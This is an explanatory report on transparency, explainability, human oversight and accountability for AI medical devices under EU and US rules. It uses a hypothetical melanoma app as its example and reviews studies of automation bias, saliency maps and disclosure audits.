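EUDAMED is the EU's public database for devices. The European Commission designed it with six modules, and the work took years longer than planned. Four became mandatory on 28 May 2026, according to *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), a notice from the Austrian regulator BASG. These four cover companies, devices, notified bodies and their certificates, and market surveillance. Manufacturers must now register a new device before they first sell it, as Mondaq's *New medical device and IVD registration and transparency requirements* explains.

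In *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone*, the industry association MedTech Europe welcomed the "visibility" that the database gives the public. Anyone can look up who makes a device, what class it is in and who certified it, which was often difficult before. But the market surveillance module is closed to the public, and the two modules that would give outsiders the most information about safety, on clinical investigations and on incidents after sale, are still under development, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*.

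Only class III devices and implants need a public summary of their clinical evidence, so a company that successfully argues for a lower class avoids some scrutiny and does not have to publish its results. The AI Act's separate public database of high-risk systems covers the uses in Annex III, so medical devices like this one would not appear there either.

### What the FDA publishes

The FDA publishes its own account of the evidence for De Novo devices and for devices with premarket approval, which is how outsiders know how many melanomas DermaSensor missed. For 510(k) devices, the manufacturer writes the summary, or it may instead file a statement promising to send the safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing. Most AI-enabled devices take the 510(k) route, so most public summaries come from companies that have little reason to dwell on weaknesses.

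In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA suggests that manufacturers include a model card, a short standard description of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The draft includes a worked example that the melanoma company could copy, even though the guidance is not final. Another American agency had already required something similar but has just abolished the requirement.

### The end of the American model-card rule

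Many American hospitals use predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, that come with their electronic record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies these record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified systems that offer a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, known as source attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These attributes include the tool's developer and funder, its intended use, and how the developer validated it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the descriptions had to be in plain language and cover uses the tool was not suitable for.

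ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, removes the requirement. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the requirement still applies until then. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification.

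ONC had originally proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to a February letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026), which compared model cards to nutrition labels. ONC ultimately removed 14 criteria but did not change its position on model cards. It argued that clinicians rarely opened them, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The health department expects all the changes in HTI-5 together to save $1.55 billion.

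ONC is probably right that few doctors read a model card during a shift. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards were mainly for the people who buy and supervise software. In *Decision support interventions* (2024), its guide to the old criterion, ONC already expected hospitals to let only a limited set of users configure these tools. A committee deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alert needs to know which patients the developer tested it on, even if nobody reads the card after that.

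The argument that other rules cover the same ground is weaker. Nonalgorithmic points out that the FDA does not review many of the tools built into record systems, so only the discrimination rule covers them. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that could discriminate, which they can hardly do without information from the developer. ONC's decision therefore makes it harder for hospitals to fulfil the duty that ONC is relying on. Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that they do so again at every update, but small hospitals have less bargaining power than large ones.

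HTI-5 makes little difference to the melanoma company. The requirement applied to tools that the makers of record systems themselves supplied, and the melanoma software is a separate product. It is also a device, so the FDA would review it anyway.

### Explaining a single result

A doctor can know a product's accuracy, training data and weak points but still not know why it flagged a particular mole. Explainability, in the narrow sense, means giving reasons for a single output. For software that reads images, the usual method is a saliency map, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the result.

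Suppose *f(x)* is the score that the software computes from a photograph *x*, and *xᵢ* is the brightness of one pixel. The simplest saliency map uses |∂f/∂xᵢ| for every pixel, which measures how sensitive the score is to a slight change in that pixel's brightness. The software overlays these values on the photograph as colours, often with red for the highest. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, does a similar calculation on larger regions in one of the network's later stages and produces a smoother patch of colour.

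Several teams have found the maps unreliable, though they look persuasive. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values in trained networks with random numbers, erasing what the networks had learned, and drew the maps again. A map that reflects what a model has learned should then change a great deal. Maps from two well-known methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed and mostly traced edges in the picture. On a photograph of a mole, such a map could outline the border, as a dermatologist might, even if the model had learned nothing about melanoma. The simple gradient map and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test.

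In 2021, Nishanth Arun and colleagues tested eight methods for mapping which parts of a chest X-ray influenced a neural network's output. They checked whether the maps located the disease, changed when the researchers randomized the network's values, and stayed similar when the researchers retrained the network or used a different one. Every method failed at least one test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best method scored 0.22 for locating collapsed lungs, while a network trained to outline them scored 0.40. A year later, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions. The radiologists were better at locating the disease, especially when it was small or had a complicated shape. Many early melanomas also have complicated shapes.

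A map that locates disease poorly may still show correctly what the model relied on. If a model identifies collapsed lungs from the tube that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map should highlight the tube. Adebayo's test is more damaging because its results can't be explained this way.

### Is validated performance enough?

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer false hope to doctors who want reassurance about individual patients. Even an accurate heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced the model's output, not which features in those parts mattered. If the reddest area is one corner of a mole, the doctor can't tell whether the software responded to the colour, the border or a reflection, and may assume it was whatever a dermatologist would have noticed. The researchers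 recommended thorough validation instead. The philosopher Alex John London had similarly argued in 2019 that doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it did work.

The comparison with aspirin is good but incomplete. A clinical trial can justify using the melanoma software in general, but it doesn't help a doctor who finds a mole suspicious when the software doesn't flag it. The doctor knows that the software misses about one melanoma in ten, but not whether this is one of them. Julia Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that such disagreements require explanations, since either the doctor or the system could be wrong. A doctor who could see that the software had responded mostly to a pen mark beside the mole would have a good reason to overrule it.

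Amann and colleagues are right about what the doctor needs, but saliency maps seldom provide it. It may be more useful for the software to show how close the score was to the threshold, or to warn that the photograph is unlike those in its training data. Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, has argued since 2019 that for important decisions developers should build models whose reasoning people can follow, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Melanoma software built this way might rate the mole's asymmetry, border and colour separately, so that a doctor who saw a ragged border could notice that the software had rated it as smooth. Such models may be hard to build for photographs without losing accuracy, and studies of whether explanations help doctors catch errors have had mixed results.

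Explanations may be more valuable to developers and assessors, who can look for patterns across thousands of images. Alex DeGrave and colleagues used generative AI to alter photographs of skin lesions until five dermatology models changed their classifications, then asked dermatologists to describe the differences. The models relied on patterns of pigment, as doctors do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The melanoma company would want to know this before launch, and a doctor looking at one patient at a time would be unlikely to discover it.

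### What device law requires by way of explanation

No general device rule in the EU, the United States or Great Britain requires software to explain each result. Annex I of the MDR does not mention explainability. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest. It requires that users be able to interpret the output, which a clear label and a well-described score may achieve. Instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". No harmonised standard makes these requirements more precise.

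The American, Canadian and British regulators took a similar position in their joint transparency principles of 2024. They want manufacturers to communicate a model's logic "when available", so they accept that it sometimes won't be available.

American law gives developers a reason to explain their software's recommendations in one situation. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises health professionals is not legally a device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The developer of a tool that suggests drug doses could therefore avoid FDA review partly by showing the tool's reasoning. The melanoma company could not use this exemption because it excludes software that analyses medical images.

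### An audit of European products

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) assessed how much manufacturers publicly disclose about the 14 AI products for radiology that a Dutch university's online catalogue listed as class IIb under the MDR in January 2023. They searched the companies' websites, the catalogue, EUDAMED and freely available papers with at least one company author. They then answered 55 questions about each product's purpose, development, ethics, validation and limits, giving one point for full information and half a point for partial information.

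The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. All 14 products, from 13 companies, had at least partial information available about the software's inputs and outputs. Companies had published performance results for ten products, but disclosed nothing about the training data of seven. For five products, they had published at least a partial comparison between demographic groups. No company described how it would monitor its product for bias. Six products explained their output to the user, but only one company had published a test of whether the explanation pointed to the disease.

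EUDAMED added almost no information. It listed only four of the products, one of them in a different class under the older rules. Only one entry had the clinical investigations field filled in, and it recorded that there had been none in the EU.

In this exploratory study, one researcher did all the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each company's website. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed information, but reasonably add that few doctors would search for longer. The total scores are hard to interpret because every question counts equally, so a company gains as much from naming the imaging equipment behind its training data as from publishing its accuracy. The answers to individual questions are more informative, but they are nearly four years old and predate both the AI Act and compulsory registration in EUDAMED.

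### An audit of American summaries

The most recent large audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), searched 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for words such as "bias", "usability" and "repeatability". Seven researchers then read the passages to decide whether they contained real evidence for any of the six FUTURE-AI principles. They did not count passing references or, for usability, a bare mention of the general standard.

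The researchers excluded 586 summaries because they contained no relevant evidence, and based their percentages on the remaining 519. Their headline figure is that 24.7% of these had no evidence for any principle. But the audit was meant to find summaries with no relevant evidence, so leaving out 586 of them makes disclosure look better than it was. The table gives the shares with and without the excluded summaries.

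| Principle | Summaries with evidence | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality (use in other places) | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| At least one of the six | 391 | 75.3% | 35.4% |
| All six | 0 | 0% | 0% |

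The last column assumes that the excluded summaries contained no relevant evidence. This is probably close to the truth, because the researchers also read summaries without any of the keywords to check that the search had not missed any. Someone who picked a device at random from the FDA's list would therefore have about a one in three chance, not three in four, of finding public evidence on any of the principles.

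Encouragingly, the share of summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Overall, later summaries were not clearly more likely to cover three or more principles, as the odds rose by an estimated 2% a year, with an interval from a 12% fall to a 19% rise. These trends are also based on the 519 summaries, so they could look different if the share that the researchers excluded changed from year to year.

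Lekadir, one of the auditors, led the work on FUTURE-AI, and not everyone would choose the same six principles. A manufacturer might fairly object that a summary is no worse without a saliency map, because the maps perform poorly in tests. Leaving out evidence of fairness would be harder to defend, because the auditors accepted a simple comparison between groups of patients.

An earlier review, by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues in 2024, checked the FDA's documents on 692 AI-enabled devices for more basic facts. Salih and colleagues cite its finding that only 3.6% of the devices had a public record of the race or ethnicity of the people in the validation data. The documents omitted age for 81.6% of the devices and socioeconomic information for 99.1%. Age is easy to record and affects the risk of many diseases, so its absence is more surprising than that of income or education.

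### What a missing statement means

None of these audits can show that a manufacturer skipped a test. The melanoma company could have studied every patient group, given the FDA all the results and left them out of a three-page summary. Both research teams accept this. An audit could also give too much credit, since a summary could earn its point for fairness with a comparison that included only a dozen patients with dark skin. The audits measure how much an outsider can learn about the devices, and provide little evidence of how safe or fair they are.

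This is still a serious finding for anyone choosing a product. If two companies sell melanoma software and neither publishes its results by skin tone, a practice can't tell which product works better across skin tones, and the company that did the more careful study gets no reward for it.

### Trade secrets and independent checking

Fehr and colleagues think companies disclose so little mainly because nobody requires more, but they also mention trade secrecy. That concern is partly legitimate, because the melanoma company may have spent years collecting and labelling photographs, and a competitor with its data and code could catch up in months. The photographs are also patients' health data, which the company can't simply publish.

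Secrecy about results is much harder to defend. Knowing that a product missed 5 of 20 melanomas in darker skin would not help anyone build a rival. The company might lose sales, but only because buyers would understand the product better. The makers of DermaSensor and IDx-DR sold their products even though the number of cases each had missed was public. The MDR protects trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest.

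Outsiders can also check a product without knowing how it works. Researchers could test Epic's sepsis model because hospitals were already using it, and they needed only its scores and the patients' records. For skin software, an independent laboratory could keep its own collection of photographs with biopsy results, run every product on it and publish the figures. The companies would not have to reveal their models, and they could not train on photographs they had never seen. Somebody would have to pay for the collection, which would need hundreds of melanomas in darker skin to be useful. The laboratory might still miss a weakness that it would have suspected had it seen the training data, so there is a good case for also giving auditors confidential access to those data, much as Article 43(3) of the AI Act does for notified bodies.

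Salih and colleagues propose a standard section on trustworthiness in every FDA summary, and Fehr and colleagues would make publication a condition of authorisation. A standard section would take manufacturers little work because they already have most of the information, but if it were optional, companies with poor results would leave it blank. If publication were compulsory, a company that had to publish every subgroup result might test fewer subgroups, so regulators would have to require the tests too. For the melanoma software, a useful public summary could fit on one page. It would give the number of melanomas found and missed, broken down by skin tone, age and body site; the phones used; and the countries and clinics that supplied the training photographs.

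## Human oversight: testing the clinician and the software together

A doctor who has read all of the melanoma company's results still has to decide what to do when a mole looks wrong but the software does not flag it. The company relies heavily on that doctor. It can argue for a lower risk class because a doctor makes the final decision, and it assumes in its risk analysis that some doctors will refer patients the software has not flagged. Studies of how often doctors catch an AI system's mistakes have had fairly discouraging results.

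### What the AI Act asks of the product and the practice

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
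- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

The manufacturer can build these safeguards into the product, leave some to the organisation that uses it, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out that organisation's own duties. A hospital or practice must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the software may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend use. In a small practice, the overseer will probably be the general practitioner who uses the software between patients.

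Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the manufacturer only has to enable users to remain aware of automation bias, and does not have to show that users resist it. The duty also falls on the manufacturer alone, although the bias depends partly on working conditions, which the practice controls. They suggest that harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias. Without such a standard, a manufacturer could argue that a sentence in the instructions is enough. Like the rest of the Act's high-risk duties, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to devices.

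### Turning oversight into tasks

Manufacturers already have a method for studying how people use their devices. Under IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering, they describe the users, the setting and the tasks, and then look for use errors. A use error is something the user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. The manufacturer tests early designs with a few users, improves the designs, and then runs a final test, called a summative evaluation, in which representative users carry out the tasks where a mistake could cause harm. The table applies this method to the melanoma software.

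| Ability in Article 14 | Task in the final test | Use error |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the limits | Examine a lesion under a nail, which the instructions exclude | Relies on the software's result |
| Notice faults | Examine three different lesions that all get an identical score | Carries on as normal |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Examine an ugly mole that the software does not flag | Sends the patient home |
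| Interpret the output | Deal with a photograph that the software has rejected | Treats the lack of a result as good news |
| Override or stop | Respond to a notice that this version is faulty | Keeps using it |

FDA guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If one doctor in ten would make a particular error, a test with 15 doctors has about a 79% chance of revealing it. A test of this size is enough to find a confusing screen, but not to measure how often doctors make errors. The standard has no pass mark, and manufacturers mostly have to work out why each error happened and whether a better design would prevent it.

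The example of the ugly mole shows the limits of this method. A doctor who sends the patient home may have trusted the software too much, or may have thought the mole harmless before seeing the software's result. To tell the difference, researchers need many cases and must know what the doctor would have decided alone.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour the suggestions of automated systems, even over other evidence. It can lead a doctor to follow a wrong suggestion, or to overlook something because the system raised no alarm.

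*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that most resembles the use of the melanoma software. The researchers showed 50 general practitioners ten skin lesions with patient details, then the output of an invented AI tool. The tool was right about eight lesions, but called one cancer benign and one benign lesion malignant. On the five everyday lesions, where the tool was right, correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. On the two where it was wrong, they fell from 46% to 22%, and correct decisions about what to do next fell from 54% to 25%. The doctors abandoned at least 24 of their 46 correct diagnoses on these two lesions. They knew that no patient was at risk, and a result based on two lesions is not very precise. Three of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics, which sells skin-cancer AI, but the finding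 is unfavourable to such products.

Specialists also sometimes follow incorrect AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, 12 dermatologists each classified 100 images as melanoma or harmless mole. With AI support, their sensitivity rose from 59.4% to 74.6%. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time.

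*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the largest drops in accuracy. In their experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers did not compare these results with unaided readings, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than in clinical use.

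Software may do more harm by failing to flag a disease than by flagging a healthy case. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which ten readers judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The readers seem to have dismissed false flags fairly well but searched less carefully where there was no flag. This is a concern for the melanoma software, whose most dangerous error is failing to flag a melanoma.

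### Experience, explanations and training

Experience often helps clinicians resist wrong advice from AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable with or without it. Among general practitioners, experience with skin may matter more than years in practice. In the study by Micocci and colleagues, those who resisted the wrong advice were more likely to use a dermatoscope (a magnifier for skin) regularly, though most of the 50 practitioners did not.

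Explanations have helped less than regulators hoped. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points if the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions. The difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). One of the biased models predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still agreed with it. This is particularly worrying because heat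 maps are often unreliable, and these clinicians overlooked the model's flaw even when the maps showed it correctly.

The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 asks for does not seem to be enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received AI output with errors in three of six cases still scored 14 points lower than those who received none. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger drop.

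Doctors also ignore good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, so they gained almost nothing from a model that outscored them. A doctor who overrode the melanoma software at random would look independent but would miss cancers the software had found.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

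A doctor can correct the software only if they can still recognise a melanoma unaided. The best-known evidence that such skills may decline comes from colonoscopy, in which AI marks possible polyps on the screen. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI.

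AI may not have been the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been busier. The researchers also did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas. Experienced endoscopists found at least one such polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Inexperienced endoscopists did better with AI and showed no significant loss or gain afterwards. This is reassuring, but the confidence interval for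 the experienced group is also consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study.

It is too early to say that AI erodes doctors' skills, but the possibility is serious enough to check. This is especially true for general practitioners, who may see a melanoma only every few years and have little chance to practise. Once a year, a clinic could ask its doctors to judge, without the software, a set of photographs with known diagnoses.

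### Reader studies

In a reader study, the same clinicians judge the same cases with and without the software, and researchers compare both sets of answers with the true diagnoses. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, left six weeks between the two rounds, which gives readers time to forget the cases. Ideally, half the readers start with the software, so that improvement from practice is not mistaken for a benefit of the software.

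A reader study tests oversight better than the software's own accuracy does, because patients depend on what the doctor finally decides. For the melanoma software, the share of melanomas that lead to a referral is

share referred = s × a + (1 − s) × b

where *s* is the software's sensitivity, *a* is the share of flagged melanomas that the doctor refers, and *b* is the share of unflagged melanomas that the doctor refers anyway. Suppose *a* is 97%, and doctors without the software refer 83% of melanomas. (These figures are invented, but primary care physicians caught the same share of high-risk lesions in DermaSensor's study.) The table shows the share referred for two values of *s* and *b*.

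| Software's sensitivity | Doctor refers 60% of unflagged melanomas | Doctor refers 20% of unflagged melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| 75% | 87.8% | 77.8% |

When the software's sensitivity is 90%, even doctors who trust it too much find more melanomas than they would alone. If its sensitivity later falls to 75%, perhaps because of a new phone, careful doctors still find more melanomas with it than without it, but overly trusting ones find fewer. Oversight therefore matters most when the software has deteriorated, which is also when a sensitivity figure from before launch is least useful.

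Reader studies are artificial too. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, who were partly studying how a high share of cancers affects radiologists, used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases. General practitioners who expect melanomas in a test may look harder than they would in a practice where one lesion in 50 is a melanoma. The FDA's special controls for skin-lesion devices used by dermatologists require evidence that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it, but Article 14 has no such requirement.

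### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial in real practice avoids most of these problems. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or, as usual, by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. The full results appeared in January 2026.

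Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the usual arrangement, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to Sánchez, the AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between two screening rounds, and they may include cancers that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). This met the trial's standard for showing that the new arrangement was no worse. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected with AI would never have caused harm.

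These results do not contradict the experiments with wrong advice. The trial measured the combined effect of good and bad advice, and in Sweden the good advice evidently helped more than the bad advice harmed. But the trial was not designed to show how often radiologists corrected the AI, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if the AI became less accurate.

### An oversight test for the melanoma software

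Few companies could afford a trial on that scale, but the melanoma company could run a reader study with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that the testers insert on purpose. The design and figures below are invented. The company recruits 60 general practitioners with no special interest in dermatology. Each judges 40 lesions twice, six weeks apart, with the software in one round and without it in the other. For each lesion, they see a photograph and a short history, and have about as much time as in a normal consultation to decide whether to refer the patient. They know that the software makes mistakes, but not how many or where.

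Each set has 12 melanomas and 28 harmless lesions. The software appears to miss four of the melanomas and to flag four of the harmless lesions, so one output in five is wrong. The earlier example of 1,000 lesions in general practice had about the same error rate, but nearly all the errors there were false alarms. The testers draw each doctor's lesions from a large pool so that the result does not depend on four unusual melanomas.

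The main measure is the override rate, the share of melanomas without a flag that doctors refer anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That rule also blames the AI for mistakes that the doctor would have made alone, so the melanoma company compares each answer with the same doctor's unaided decision. To pass, the product has to meet three conditions:

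- The override rate is at most 10 percentage points below the share of the same melanomas that the doctors refer unaided, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the drop is within this limit.
- Doctors refer at least 95% of the melanomas that the software flags.
- Doctors refer more melanomas in total with the software than without it.

In the first test, doctors refer 168 of the 240 seeded misses unaided (70%) but only 120 with the software (50%), so the product fails. The company changes the screen so that doctors have to enter their own decision before they see the result, and it replaces "no flag" with "not flagged: about 1 melanoma in 10 gets no flag". In a second test, 60 new doctors refer 170 of the seeded misses unaided and 161 with the software. In 21 cases a doctor refers the melanoma only when unaided, and in 12 only with the software. The drop is 3.75 percentage points, with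 an interval from about −1 to 8. The interval should be somewhat wider, because one doctor's four answers are not independent. The product passes if the upper end is still below 10 and the other two conditions hold.

The limit of 10 points is a value judgement, but the company can explain its effect on patients. The software misses 10 of every 100 melanomas, so a 10-point drop in the referral rate for those cases would leave one more melanoma patient in 100 without a referral. The company sets no minimum for overriding false alarms. If doctors learned to dismiss flags, they would probably dismiss some correct ones too.

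The test probably makes the product look better than it is, because doctors who know they are being watched are likely to be more careful. Sánchez suggests also monitoring how often clinicians disagree with AI in practice, but notes that nobody has validated this as a safety measure. A low rate could mean either that doctors have stopped thinking for themselves or that the software is rarely wrong.

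### Devices that act without a clinician

Some products have no doctor to test alongside the software. The staff who photograph eyes for IDx-DR cannot read the images, so they can't notice a wrong result. Article 14 allows for this by requiring oversight that suits the system's autonomy. Here that means checking the whole service, for example by having an eye specialist reread a random sample of images and making sure that patients without a result see a clinician. Before sale, the right thing to test is the software's own accuracy, which would be an incomplete measure if a doctor made the decision.

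Hospitals can also reserve human checks for the decisions where an error would do most harm. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, an audit at a British hospital trust, covered 1,230 suspicious lesions that an AI system had assessed. For 711 of them, the patient saw a dermatologist in person without a dermatologist first reviewing the AI's assessment. A dermatologist reviewed the other 519 before the trust either discharged the patient or arranged an appointment, so no patient was discharged on the AI's assessment alone.

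### Does a human check only move the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system they barely control goes wrong, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that people generally cannot oversee algorithms in the way policies expect, and that requiring them to do so makes faulty systems look safe. He would require agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. On this view, leaving the final decision to the doctor protects the melanoma company more than the patient.

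The experiments support much of this criticism. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove in court, partly because for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer would have been. But a biopsy usually settles whether a lesion was a melanoma, so the melanoma company can measure whether doctors catch the software's errors, regardless of who would be legally liable for them.

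Assessors can ask for such evidence before the AI Act applies, because ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that each risk control is effective. If the company lists the doctor's judgement as a control against missed melanomas, the notified body can ask for the override rate. If that rate were only 20%, doctors would fail to catch four out of five melanomas that the software missed, and the company would have to include those cases in its risk estimate.

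## Accountability: responsible persons, records, incident reports and liability

The software and the doctor will sometimes miss the same melanoma. An inspector or judge dealing with such a case needs to know who was responsible, what the company and the doctor recorded, who had to report the harm, and who pays for it. The principle that someone should answer for an AI system is too general to be much help with these questions. EU law covers most of them in some detail, but it is weakest on records, because companies and medical practices may be able to delete their logs long before a missed cancer is discovered.

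### Who is responsible

The manufacturer is responsible for the product. Anyone who sells it under their own name, changes its intended purpose or modifies it enough to affect its compliance takes over the manufacturer's duties. A hospital that retrained the melanoma software on its own photographs and supplied it to other hospitals would probably take on those duties.

The European Union's MDR also requires every manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person needs a degree in law, medicine, engineering or another relevant subject and a year's experience in device regulation or quality management, or four years' experience without the degree. Small companies can use an outside expert. The person must ensure that the company checks its devices before release, keeps the technical file up to date, monitors its products after sale and reports incidents.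 The company may not penalise the person for doing this job properly, which matters when the right decision is to delay a launch.

The person who signs off a new version of the melanoma model needs no qualification in AI, so they may depend heavily on the engineers who built it. The device reform would remove the detailed qualification rules, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. A company could then appoint a machine-learning specialist with no regulatory background, or someone who knows little about either subject. As of June 2026, the full Parliament was aiming to vote on the reform in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU.

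The quality management system covers everyone else's responsibilities. Most device companies follow ISO 13485, which the EU has cited as a harmonised standard for the MDR. It requires written procedures for approving design changes, choosing suppliers, releasing products, handling complaints and correcting the causes of faults. The melanoma company would therefore have a record of who approved the brightness limit for photographs and what evidence they had seen.

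Article 17 of the AI Act lists 13 elements for a quality management system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Much of the list overlaps with ISO 13485. The main additions are procedures for managing data, from collection and labelling to retention, and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for everything on the list. The company can add these to its existing system.

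### What the company has to keep

Under the AI Act, the company must keep its technical documentation for ten years after it puts the system on the market. The MDR also requires ten years, but counts them from the sale of the last device. For software that changes several times a year, the documentation is useful only with strict version control. "Version 2.1" has to refer to one exact combination of code, trained model, threshold and image processing, and the company has to be able to run that combination again years later. It should also know which photographs it used to train and test that version.

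Logs record what happens each time a system is used. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks, monitor the product after sale and check how it operates. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, so the manufacturer of a medical device has to work out what to record. The manufacturer and the practice must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months.

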